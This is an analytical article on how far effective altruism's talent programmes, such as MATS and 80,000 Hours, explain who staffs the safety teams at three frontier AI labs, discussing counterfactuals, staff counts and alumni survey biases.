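# How far effective altruism's talent programmes account for the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

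## The safety teams, the programmes and the question of credit

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how they can do the most good. Part of the movement regards advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. For about a decade, organisations close to EA have paid for advice, courses and fellowships that bring people into AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI. Many of those people now work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the frontier labs (companies that train the most capable AI models). A list of who attended which programme cannot show how different the labs' safety teams would be without the programmes.

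An invented example shows why. Hanna studies physics and joins her university's EA group in her first year, where a friend lends her a book on the risks of advanced AI. Before graduating, she books a call with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and the adviser suggests she apply to MATS, a research fellowship. She spends twelve weeks there under a mentor from a frontier lab and co-writes a paper. A few months later, she is hired by the lab's alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people intend.

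The lab might have lost nothing if the student group had never existed, since Hanna might have found 80,000 Hours through a web search. If she had missed the call, her friend might have told her about MATS. Without MATS, she might have taken a doctorate and arrived four years later, or gone to a hedge fund and never arrived. In each case the lab would still have had a vacancy and many other applications. The group, the charity and the fellowship can nevertheless all truthfully report that they helped her.

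### Effective altruism and the labs

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. The idea was to treat giving as a calculation of how much good each dollar does. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, says EA encourages people to "combine compassion and care with evidence and reason" (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*).

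Effective altruism's move from charity into AI companies rests on its adherents' beliefs about AI. Many of them, Forlini writes, think that AI could do humanity great good but may well destroy it unless someone finds a way to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. People who believe this and choose their careers by the good they expect to do have an obvious reason to want to work at the companies that build those systems. By September 2026 the connection between EA and AI companies had become a political target, and officials in the Trump administration, which opposes AI regulation, were attacking EA by name.

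OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Most of their technical staff do capabilities work, which aims to make the models more powerful. The safety teams are the staff who mainly work on alignment, interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model), tests for dangerous capabilities, or related research on preventing harm. Anthropic names three such teams in a notice recruiting outside researchers: Alignment Science, Alignment Training and Alignment Stress-Testing.

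It is not clear which jobs count as safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review last substantially updated in August 2024, also treats writing a lab's rules for releasing models and guarding its models against theft as risk-reducing work. Constantin's *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (2026) reports that Anthropic has been recruiting analysts to stop its AI from helping anyone build a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, one of its teams studies how AI affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and Anthropic describes the whole company as "an AI safety and research company". An expert on nuclear weapons is much less likely than Hanna to have come through a student EA group, so the size of the safety teams and the programmes' share of them both depend on which jobs are counted.

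### The programmes and the money behind them

A talent programme is any organised effort to bring people into AI safety. Practitioners call this activity fieldbuilding and justify it by its leverage. 80,000 Hours writes in *Building the field of AI safety* that an hour of good fieldbuilding "can enable many hours of direct work". But if Hanna would have put in those hours anyway, the adviser's hour enabled very little.

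In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, the charity 80,000 Hours describes a website, a podcast and a video channel that inform people about the problem, and three services that try to move them into jobs. Advisers hold around 1,400 one-to-one calls a year to discuss people's plans and offer introductions. A job board lists about 5,000 openings a year. A "sourcing" service sends hiring managers lists of promising candidates, but does not pitch the jobs to the candidates or help to assess them. Each list used to take staff two to five hours, but can now take five minutes because a language model does most of the searching. In early 2025 the charity, which had long advised on a range of causes, focused its proactive work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

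MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, helps people at a later stage of entering the field. It gives fellows a stipend, money for computing and an experienced mentor while they do a research project, usually for about twelve weeks, with an extension for many. Some of the mentors work at the three labs. Unlike a careers call, the programme can therefore leave a fellow with published research and a future colleague who has seen them do it.

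Both 80,000 Hours and MATS depend on Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its founding partners are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* puts the charity's total donations at about £45 million by January 2026, with more than £20 million from Coefficient Giving and no more than £2 million from any other donor. MATS depends on Coefficient Giving even more heavily. The entries in MATS's *Financial Transparency* show about $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025, of which about $20.0 million came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Total cash donations in 2024 were roughly $6.2 million.

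This shared funder makes it harder to estimate each programme's effect by imagining that programme alone removed. Coefficient Giving also supports university EA groups, so it may have helped fund every step of Hanna's path. The other two organisations might still have reached her if the student group hadn't existed, but all three would be smaller without Coefficient Giving, unless other donors stepped in.

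The labs themselves pay MATS very little. MATS lists Anthropic credits worth $35,000 in late 2024, Google credits worth $100,000 in November 2025 and OpenAI subscriptions worth $120,000 in March 2026. The time their researchers spend mentoring is probably worth more. The labs might pay for training if they had to, but a company has little reason to buy what a philanthropist already provides free.

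### Three counterfactual questions

A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. People who argue about the labs' safety teams often treat three such effects as one.

*Would this person have entered the field?* Answering this means comparing Hanna's actual career with the one she would have had without the programme. The answer need not be yes or no, because a programme may bring someone in earlier, or better trained, without being the reason they came. Hanna is better placed than anyone else to judge, but even she can only estimate what she would have done otherwise.

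Replaceability is the extent to which a person of similar ability would have filled the same post. If the runner-up was nearly as good as the person hired, the lab gained only the small difference in their ability. The field may have gained more, since the runner-up is now free to work elsewhere. But the runner-up may also have been a MATS fellow. In that case, if MATS had rejected only Hanna, the lab would have hired the runner-up and lost little, but if MATS had never existed, the lab might have had neither of them. The effect of the whole programme therefore can't be estimated by multiplying the effect of one graduate by the number of graduates.

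*Would the team have existed?* The other two questions assume there was a job to fill. Someone had to persuade a company to set up an alignment team and pay for it. If those people came out of the EA movement, the programmes could matter even to team members who have never heard of them. Neither Hanna nor the manager who hired her is well placed to answer this question; the evidence is in each lab's history.

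A made-up example shows how far estimates can differ even when nobody has a fact wrong about any individual. A team has twenty members, ten of whom came through talent programmes. Six of those ten would never have entered the field otherwise, but the lab could have filled four of the six seats with equally good people. The programmes' effect on the team is therefore two people. Someone who counts programme ties, meaning documented links between a person and a programme, will report ten. If the team would not have existed without the programmes, the effect is twenty people, including ten who had no contact with any programme.

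Careful organisations also confuse whether a particular candidate would have been hired with whether the post would have been filled. 80,000 Hours credits its sourcing service with cases in which someone took a role "that otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", on the grounds that the employer was not already considering the candidate and the candidate had not applied by another route. This is good evidence that the candidate would not otherwise have got the job, but much weaker evidence that the post would have stayed empty, because the employer could have gone on looking. 80,000 Hours does acknowledge that, in headhunting, it is hard to establish firmly what would otherwise have happened.

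### Three answers

One view is that the programmes built the teams. In the announcement of its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) says that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It also gives an economic reason to think that companies would not have done this alone: the rewards for more capable AI come quickly and go to the company, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on others, so competition pushes each lab to spend too little on safety. The view also fits individual careers, such as that of Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and whose change of plan 80,000 Hours has published on its site. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post on the EA Forum, says that fellowships seem to be the default way for researchers to enter the field, although it adds that little is known about how many fellows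 stay. But even if fellowships are now the default route, the same researchers might have entered the field another way without them.

Others think the labs would have staffed the teams anyway. Companies want models that follow instructions and do not help terrorists, and they have the money to recruit. Anthropic's Residency, for which applications closed on November 22, 2026, is a good example. It takes professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into safety work, requires no background in machine learning, and pays an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 for placements of six weeks to six months. Anthropic already ran a fellows programme for newer researchers, and it says many of its senior people started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers.

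This is strong evidence about 2026 but rather weak evidence about earlier years, when the field was small and a lab had few people to recruit or to act as mentors. The Residency's list of potential mentors includes Perez and Evan Hubinger. Hubinger came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on alignment long before the labs had safety teams. If the older programmes helped to produce the people who now run the labs' in-house training, that training cannot show that the older programmes were unnecessary.

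A third camp grants that the programmes had a large effect but thinks much of it was bad, because they mostly supplied companies racing one another to build dangerous systems. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, another EA Forum post, argues that looking serious about safety helps labs "recruit idealistic capability researchers", lobby politicians and sell to consumers, and that managers can order safety staff to do other work. It also quotes the view that the EA and rationalist communities played a substantial part in founding all three labs. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to the companies. The ties are now also financial. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and Shultz complains that the listing made fortunes for employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic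 to the movement.

Some insiders share the worry about racing. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September over the risk of human extinction, and that the heads of frontier labs then called for a slowdown. 80,000 Hours accepts that most jobs at these companies speed up AI, but guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance. Its example of why this is hard to judge is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. This method made models easier to control but also more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field.

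The criticism that EA's talent programmes supply workers to an AI race is hard to reconcile with the claim that the labs would have staffed their safety teams anyway. If someone just as able would have taken Hanna's job, MATS deserves little blame or praise for placing her there. A critic who holds EA responsible for the labs' growth must also give it a similar share of the credit for whatever their safety teams have achieved.

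### What depends on the answer

A funder has to decide where the next grant goes. Coefficient Giving ranks causes partly by neglectedness, because it holds that money does more good where others give less. If the labs will train and hire safety researchers at their own expense, a programme that supplies those researchers is no longer neglected, and the same grant would do more for government institutes, independent testers or academic groups that cannot match a lab's pay. If the labs would let the work lapse, the funder should keep supporting the programme. A funder persuaded by the worry about racing would keep paying to train people but stop paying to place them at the labs.

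Programmes already use estimates of this kind to decide what to offer and where to direct their graduates. 80,000 Hours paused its candidate lists in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising calls did more good for the money, and restarted them in 2023, when it knew more people and saw more jobs worth filling. A programme that counts every placement (a job or other position that it knows one of its users took up) as a full gain will favour employers who hire in large numbers, even though those employers might have found someone anyway.

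Whether EA money helped to start the team makes no difference to whether Hanna should accept its offer. Her decision depends on how much better she would be than the next candidate, whether the work would make AI safer or mainly speed up its development, and what she would do instead. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone who had just accepted such an offer, lists access to frontier models and computing power among the main attractions. 80,000 Hours calls its recommendation on these jobs "complicated" because some are probably among the best available for reducing the risk, while others may do serious harm. It advises people to be willing to leave. If a small nonprofit has also offered Hanna a job and has no second candidate, she may do more good there, even if the lab's work is more important.

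## Defining and counting the safety staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 15 full-time technical safety staff. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety (*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, 2026). McAleese and Kolter were mostly counting different jobs. McAleese found that the number of technical safety staff across the field was growing by 21% a year, and at that rate OpenAI's 15 would have become 17 by the time of the trial, so hiring explains little of the gap unless OpenAI's team grew far faster than the rest of the field.

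Suppose that ten MATS graduates work on safety at OpenAI. They would make up two-thirds of the safety staff by McAleese's count and one-twentieth by Kolter's. Anyone estimating the programmes' share therefore has to decide who counts as safety staff, and what counts as a programme tie, before reading staff biographies, because choosing the definitions afterwards would let them choose the result.

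### Who is on the team

Kolter described several teams at OpenAI. An alignment team helps to train models that "align with human values", a safety systems team works on guardrails and evaluations, and a preparedness team dealt with the company's framework for catastrophic risks. A model policy team writes the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and other teams carry out investigations. The narrowest definition of safety staff would include the alignment team and any interpretability researchers. A wider one would add the people who test models for dangerous capabilities. The broadest would also include those who build safeguards (the filters and monitors that block misuse), protect the models from theft or write policy.

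The wider the definition, the less the staff resemble the people whom talent programmes train. DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team looks for recruits who think that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, tell applicants whose past jobs don't show an interest in such risks that it is "really important" to explain why they want to change direction. A MATS fellowship is an easy way to show that interest. OpenAI, however, did not require earlier experience in safety or alignment when it advertised for a researcher to make its AI agents safer.

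Job titles only partly identify safety staff. Anthropic's *Join our team* advertises research posts in Alignment Science, Interpretability and Societal Impacts, and in a Frontier Red Team that has separate openings for cyberattacks and for autonomy. It also advertises for a research engineer in "Cybersecurity Reinforcement Learning", which could mean teaching a model to defend computers, making it a better hacker, or both. The boundary is unclear even for interpretability. An Anthropic advertisement for a job on that team mentions a project on model architectures that involves working with Pretraining, the capabilities group responsible for the first and largest stage of a model's training. It makes sense to classify people by what they spend most of their time on, but an outsider often can't tell what that is.

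Team names are a worse basis for counting, because companies keep changing them. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. Despite its name, the team existed to promote OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, which is different from research on controlling models. In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). A count by team name would show preparedness staff falling to zero that month, whether or not the company's effort fell. The OECD's summary mentions concern about diluted oversight, while The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the case for spreading the work out, because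 colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central risk team and forgetting them.

### The published counts

McAleese's count is the most detailed public one. It covers about 70 organisations doing technical safety work and lists 40 full-time equivalents at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The three labs account for 85 of roughly 600 people in the technical field, or about one in seven. A separate list of non-technical staff, which covers policy and governance, has ten each at OpenAI and DeepMind and no entry for Anthropic.

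When readers asked about his method, McAleese explained that he had looked at an organisation's team page, LinkedIn and what the organisation had published, and then made "an intuitive guess". For the labs, he relied partly on their research agendas and papers, and he included only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so his 85 is an estimate of the narrow team.

Several readers thought McAleese's estimate was too low. One believed DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how small the Anthropic and DeepMind figures were. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university group, at 10 people, but a researcher there estimated 18. McAleese accepted that he could be underestimating labs that had grown quickly. He also pointed out that his method leaves out staff who work on safety only some of the time, and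 a lab may have many of them.

One reader raised a cleverer objection, based on McAleese's revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought the field had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he put the 2016 figure above 100. The reader argued that he is probably missing many of today's researchers too, and that the current total may be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. The same correction would raise the count for the labs from 85 to about 130 to 170.

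McAleese gave two reasons for the higher numbers. He had added more organisations, which rather supports the objection, and he had changed how he modelled past staffing. The old model started each organisation with one person and grew it steadily, whereas the new one uses its present size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers as early as 2010. That change would raise the historical figures even if nobody had been overlooked. His 2025 count is therefore probably too low for the labs, but the revisions can't show by how much.

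The labs' own documents from 2026 do little to settle the question of numbers. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes seven areas of research at DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, from interpretability to "amplified oversight" (helping weaker overseers to supervise stronger AI systems), but gives no headcount. In 2024 one could defensibly count between 30 and 50 people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety at DeepMind, depending on where one drew the boundary, and even 50 left out people working on the safety of present-day products. The boundary has since become harder to draw. Shah and Farquhar write that their team did much of the frontier safety work in August 2024, and that a huge number of teams across Google now share it.

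The number of jobs a lab advertises is poor evidence of how many safety staff it has. Epoch AI, a research group that has analysed the labs' job postings, warns that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet, and that one listing can lead to ten hires or none. Anthropic's long list of safety vacancies is good evidence only that it wants more people.

The journalist Olson (2026) attempted a total in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, her figures were roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat adds that xAI reportedly had two or three such people and OpenAI around 200. If Olson used those numbers, about 170 remain for Anthropic and DeepMind together, compared with McAleese's 70. But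 she apparently did not define "safety", so her total may include content moderators as well as alignment researchers. It is too uncertain to use in calculating what share of safety staff came through effective altruism's programmes.

### What counts as a tie

A person's tie to a programme could be as slight as having read the 80,000 Hours website. Counting readers would credit the programmes with almost everyone in the field, including people who found the site because they already cared about AI safety. An hour's call with one of the charity's advisers is a stronger tie, but few people would mention it in a biography. A fellowship would normally appear on a CV, and a grant also leaves a public record, although the recipient may already have been doing the same research.

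Past employment at an organisation funded by effective altruists is the hardest case to classify. Counting everyone who had worked for one of Coefficient Giving's grantees would include experienced researchers who had trained at a university or a technology company. The grants paid their salaries and may have kept them in the field, but no programme had to find or train them. It is better to record such jobs in a separate category.

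The date of a person's tie to a programme also matters, because only a tie that came before their first safety job at a lab can have helped them get it. A careless coder could see a lab researcher listed as a mentor on the MATS website and record them as a graduate.

An invented lab with 80 staff shows how much these choices matter. The last column covers any tie stronger than reading a website, including the fellowships and grants in the previous column.

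| Type of work | Staff | Fellowship or grant | Any tie |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alignment and interpretability | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Safeguards | 30 | 2 | 6 |
| Security and policy | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 80 | 18 | 30 |

An admirer and a sceptic of the programmes could truthfully report very different shares of the lab's safety staff with a tie to them, depending on how they define staff and ties. The admirer could report 75% by counting only alignment and interpretability researchers as safety staff and including any tie (15 of 20). The sceptic could report 22.5% by including all 80 staff but counting only fellowships and grants as ties (18 of 80). The share is 50% with the narrow definitions of staff and ties, and 37.5% with the broad ones.

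Widening the definition of staff lowers the share who had a fellowship or grant but raises the number. Ten of the alignment and interpretability researchers had one, compared with 18 people across the whole lab. A funder counting the people its money reached needs the number, while someone asking how much alignment research depends on the programmes needs the share among alignment researchers. A published roster should therefore keep its categories separate, so that readers can calculate the figures for other definitions.

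### Building a roster from papers

An outsider can start a roster by collecting the names on a lab's recent safety papers. *Google Deepmind*, an entry in Shallow Review's catalogue of technical safety research, lists 30 authors for *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, three for a paper on a training method called MONA and five for a paper on reducing flattery and jailbreaks. Without repeats, that makes 32 people. They include Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and so could hardly have got there through a fellowship. Others work in different parts of the company, so the names on a big position paper need checking before anyone counts them as safety staff.

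The count should also exclude outside collaborators. Shah and Farquhar say their team has advised more than 70 pieces of external work in two years, and some of the co-authors on that work will never have worked at DeepMind. If a project was part of a fellowship, counting these outsiders would add people with programme ties to a staff they had not joined. But Shah and Farquhar also write that many alumni now work full-time in safety, some at DeepMind and many at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. The coder therefore has to check each author's affiliation on the paper and then their present employer.

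The opposite error is to miss staff who don't publish. Most of DeepMind's work on mitigations, such as systems that detect misuse, is unpublished, and Shah and Farquhar say their team now focuses more on getting its methods into Google's products. Shah told Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team's need for software engineers had grown relative to its need for machine learning researchers. Engineers who build monitoring systems are less likely to appear on papers, and probably less likely to have done a research fellowship. If so, a roster built from papers would overstate the programmes' share of the team, perhaps by a lot.

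The next step is to look up each person's public biography and record any tie, with its type, date and exact wording. Two people should code the biographies separately and compare results, because many cases require judgement. Shah, for example, writes on his EA Forum profile that he used to run the EA groups at UC Berkeley and the University of Washington, and that he did his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. A coder who counts only fellowships and grants would record no tie from this profile, while one who counts student groups would record two. Even those two are ambiguous, because someone who runs a group may not have needed recruiting himself. Shah doesn't say there whether the groups influenced his choice of career.

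Nobody seems to have published a census of this kind for any of the three labs. McAleese counted staff but did not record how they had arrived. Surveys of programme alumni can't show what share of a lab's team they make up without a count of the whole team. Until someone carries out such a census, any exact percentage for the programmes' share of these teams is a guess, and a percentage without definitions means little.

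### What people leave out of their biographies

Staff biographies are short, and their subjects can leave out ties to talent programmes. If nobody invents a tie, the share of staff a coder finds with one equals the true share multiplied by the proportion of those people who disclose it. For example, if 40% of a team once had an advice call and a quarter of them mention it, the coder will find 10%. Disclosure is probably much higher for fellowships than for calls or student groups, so comparing these ties by how often they appear in biographies would make fellowships look more important than they are.

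Some people have no public biography. In the invented lab, ten of the 20 alignment and interpretability researchers had held a fellowship or grant. Suppose four of the other ten can't be found online. A coder who drops those four will report 10 out of 16, or 62.5%, when the true share is 50%. It is more honest to report a range, from 50% if none of the four had held either to 70% if all of them had. Even the 70% limit holds only if the six people whose biographies mention no fellowship or grant really had neither.

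Programmes could help correct for this without naming anyone. MATS, for example, could check what proportion of its former fellows now at the labs mention the fellowship publicly, and publish only that proportion. Dividing the share of staff whose biographies mention MATS by that proportion would give a rough estimate of the true share, provided that fellows at each lab were about equally open about it.

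A roster should use only what people have chosen to say publicly about themselves, and not fill the gaps from guest lists, old photographs or social circles. Guesses based on friendships are often wrong, and living with effective altruists does not tie someone to a talent programme. Being labelled an effective altruist can also harm people while the movement is under political attack. Many people who accepted a fellowship have never called themselves effective altruists, so the coder should record the fellowship without inferring beliefs from it. The results should appear as totals without names, with no separate totals for very small teams, since "six of the seven" identifies nearly everyone.

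The political attacks may also lead staff to delete EA from their profiles. A repeat of the count would then find a lower share even if the labs had gone on hiring the same kinds of people. An anonymous survey by the labs would avoid most of these problems. The labs know who is on their teams, including the engineers who never publish, and they could ask about advice calls, which people don't mention in their biographies.

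## What the programmes' own records show

A programme can also check where its former users work now, and MATS and 80,000 Hours have both published figures on this. These figures give a fair idea of how many people went on to work somewhere in AI safety, but a poor idea of how many joined the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Alumni who work in AI safety

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two alumni, or 46%, replied. Of these, 49% said they were "working/interning on AI alignment/control" and another 29% said they were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups into a headline figure of 78%.

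About 35 of the MATS alumni who responded had a job or internship in alignment, and 21 were independent researchers. Based on the response rate, MATS had roughly 157 alumni by then, so about 85 did not answer.

Excluding independent researchers leaves 35 people who might have been on a lab's safety team. But the category they chose covers nonprofits and start-ups as well as labs, and interns as well as permanent staff. The respondents MATS quotes include a first-year graduate student at Oxford continuing research from the fellowship, a co-founder of a for-profit safety company, and someone about to pause a doctorate to join Evan Hubinger's team at Anthropic. Of these, only the last would count as safety staff at one of the three labs.

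The answers about job applications suggest an even smaller number. Since leaving MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and 64% of those who gave details had accepted an offer. At most about 25 people therefore reported accepting a job this way, across all kinds of employer.

The more recent figure is easier to misread. When MATS invited applications for summer 2026, it wrote that it had "accelerated 446 fellows" and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS notice for the same round gives the 80% only for alumni who graduated before 2025. The 446 include the 2025 fellows, so 80% of 446, or 357, is not a reliable count of alumni working in the field. By the time MATS advertised its autumn 2026 fellowship, the total had passed 500 and the 80% still referred to people who had finished before 2025.

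Leaving out recent graduates is reasonable, because they have had little time to find work. But none of the three notices gives the size of the older group, so nobody can turn the 80% into a number of people. There is also no explanation in the notices of how MATS found out where everyone was working. The 80% may confirm the 78% from 2024, depending on how MATS collected the data. If MATS looked up every graduate, the figure would show that the people who ignored the 2024 survey were doing about as well as those who answered. If it comes from another voluntary survey, both figures could be too high for the same reason.

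One independent dataset relies on public profiles rather than replies. It covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. MATS is the largest, with 218 people, and several of the others train people for policy work rather than technical research. The compiler used AI tools to extract career details, then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The resulting share was close to the one MATS reports for its own alumni. This supports MATS's figure only slightly, because lenient judgements could produce the same result. The compiler also called the findings directional rather than conclusive.

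The dataset is more useful for showing how much the programmes overlap. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship, and some had done two of the nine. The nine programmes' separate totals add up to 665, 18 too many. The excess would be larger if the list included earlier-stage courses, since 13 people had links to both MATS and SPAR, a part-time research programme. If each programme reported how many of its alumni work at Anthropic, the sum would exceed the actual number of alumni there.

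### Alumni at the three labs

A reader of the 2024 study asked MATS whether its alignment category included safety jobs at labs, and what percentage of fellows had gone on to work at labs in any role. MATS replied that people on the labs' safety teams had generally chosen that category. It said that its survey data on employers was incomplete, but that it was separately researching where each person had ended up and would share the results. Its later recruitment notices still combine all employers in their figures. MATS could settle the matter by publishing how many of its alumni are now on the safety team at each of the three labs.

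The compiler of the 647 profiles estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. The estimate is therefore relevant to how many fellows went into capabilities work, but not to how many were on safety teams.

MATS's follow-up of one group of fellows shows how hard the labs were to enter in 2024. MATS 5.1, a programme extension that ran from April to July 2024, had 36 participants, most of whom hoped to join a frontier lab. About five months after it ended, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so. One person had joined a lab in a technical job outside safety.

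A programme can truthfully report that most of its graduates work in AI safety even when few or none of them are on the labs' safety teams. Many of the fellows were doing independent research or a doctorate. Several worried about the top labs' requirement of three to five years of experience in software or machine learning engineering. The follow-up covers only half of one cohort, and five months is a short time to get a job at a lab, so some of these people may well have been hired since.

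An unsigned analysis of MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 appears to supply the missing figure for how many alumni work at frontier labs. It covers 106 respondents from the fourth programme onwards, grouped by their latest cohort, and has a column headed "P(frontier lab)" with values from 50% to 100%. Weighted by group size, they give 86 people out of 106, or 81%. If 81% of MATS alumni were employed at frontier labs, MATS would be the main route into the labs' safety teams.

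The column is hard to reconcile with the rest of the analysis. Another column puts between 83% and 100% of each group, or 101 of the 106 people, at an "AI safety org", so at least 81 respondents must be in both columns. This is possible if the analyst counted Anthropic, for example, as both a safety organisation and a frontier lab. But the written summary says that 50% to 80% or more of respondents work at a safety nonprofit or company, which is lower than the table shows. The summary also says that respondents credited MATS with giving them connections more often than with improving their skills, but in the accompanying table 32 people named skills and 24 named connections.

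The timing is odd too. MATS ran its seventh programme in the winter of 2024–25, so the eighth fell in the summer of 2025, just when the survey went out. The column lists 13 of the 15 respondents from the eighth programme, and all 18 from its extension, as being at a frontier lab, even though they were still fellows or had barely finished. Some may have ticked a box because they had a mentor at a lab, but this is a guess.

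The total is also hard to believe. McAleese put the whole technical safety staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 85 that September. His estimate was probably too low, and the column could include other labs or jobs outside safety. Even so, 86 alumni from a partial survey would mean that nearly everyone on those teams had been through MATS.

The analysis describes the column only as self-reported employer type, and doesn't give the question's wording or define a frontier lab. Until MATS supplies both, the column can't serve as the share of alumni at the labs. It isn't safe to use it as an upper limit either, although the analyst suggests reading the survey that way, because it may measure something other than employment at the labs.

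### Alumni who do not reply

Even a well-defined question that everyone answers honestly can give the wrong share if some kinds of people are more likely to reply. For example, a hypothetical programme has 200 alumni, of whom 20, or 10%, are on a lab's safety team. If 80% of those 20 reply but only 40% of the other alumni do, the programme will get 16 replies from people on safety teams and 72 from everyone else. It will then report that 18% of its alumni are on safety teams, nearly twice the true share.

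| | At a lab | Elsewhere | Share at a lab |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All alumni | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Replies if people at labs are twice as likely to answer | 16 | 72 | 18% |
| Replies if people at labs are half as likely to answer | 5 | 90 | 5% |

Among people who reply, the ratio of those at labs to those elsewhere equals the true ratio multiplied by how many times as likely people at labs are to reply. Here the true ratio is 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. People at labs are twice as likely to reply, so the ratio in the survey is 2 to 9, meaning two in eleven respondents are at labs. A high overall response rate helps only because it leaves less room for the two groups' rates to differ.

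Both surveys in the table have an overall response rate close to the 46% MATS achieved in 2024, so that rate alone can't show whether a survey's estimate is nearly double the true share or half of it.

The same rule shows how far the 2024 results could be off. If alumni with a job or internship in alignment were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share with one was about 32%, not 49%. The headline figure of 78% would fall to about 64% on the same assumption. Without any assumption about who replies, the headline share could be anywhere from 36% of all alumni, if none of the 85 who did not reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

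Surveys that ask whether people are still in the field probably overstate how many stayed, because those who left have less reason to fill in a form about a fellowship and may find the questions awkward. According to the analysis of the 2025 survey, its respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful. About 123 people answered that survey, little more than a quarter of the 446 fellows MATS had counted by the start of 2026, so there was more room for error than in 2024.

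The bias in a count of lab employees is harder to predict. Lab employees have good news to report, but they are also busy, and some may not want to describe their work. A few more replies to the 5.1 follow-up could have changed its finding from no successes to several. In the 2025 table, the column marks all four respondents from that same extension as being at a frontier lab. If that is correct, and they moved during the intervening year but nobody else in the group did, lab employees would be 100% of those who answered but only 11% of the 36 people in the group.

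The usual remedy is to look up the non-respondents. MATS said in 2024 that its alumni's employers were usually public knowledge, so it could check most of the 54% who did not reply without contacting them. It could then publish the shares for respondents and non-respondents side by side.

### Jobs found through 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has a different problem, because anyone can use its job board without enrolling. The charity learns of a placement only if the user or the employer reports it. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours said it knew of 142 people who landed an opportunity in 2024 that they had found on the board, and of 40 more so far in 2025. "Opportunity" includes volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs.

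The charity thinks its records may understate the true number of placements by a factor of up to three, because it hears about placements late and never hears about some. On that basis, the total for 2024 could be as high as 426. The board published 5,498 vacancies that year, so there was one known placement for every 39 vacancies, or one for every 13 using the highest estimate.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025 reports that, after a later survey of 91 organisations, the charity had learned of around 181 new placements. The update doesn't assign them all to one year, so the change from 142 to 181 isn't evidence that the board placed more people in 2025 than in 2024.

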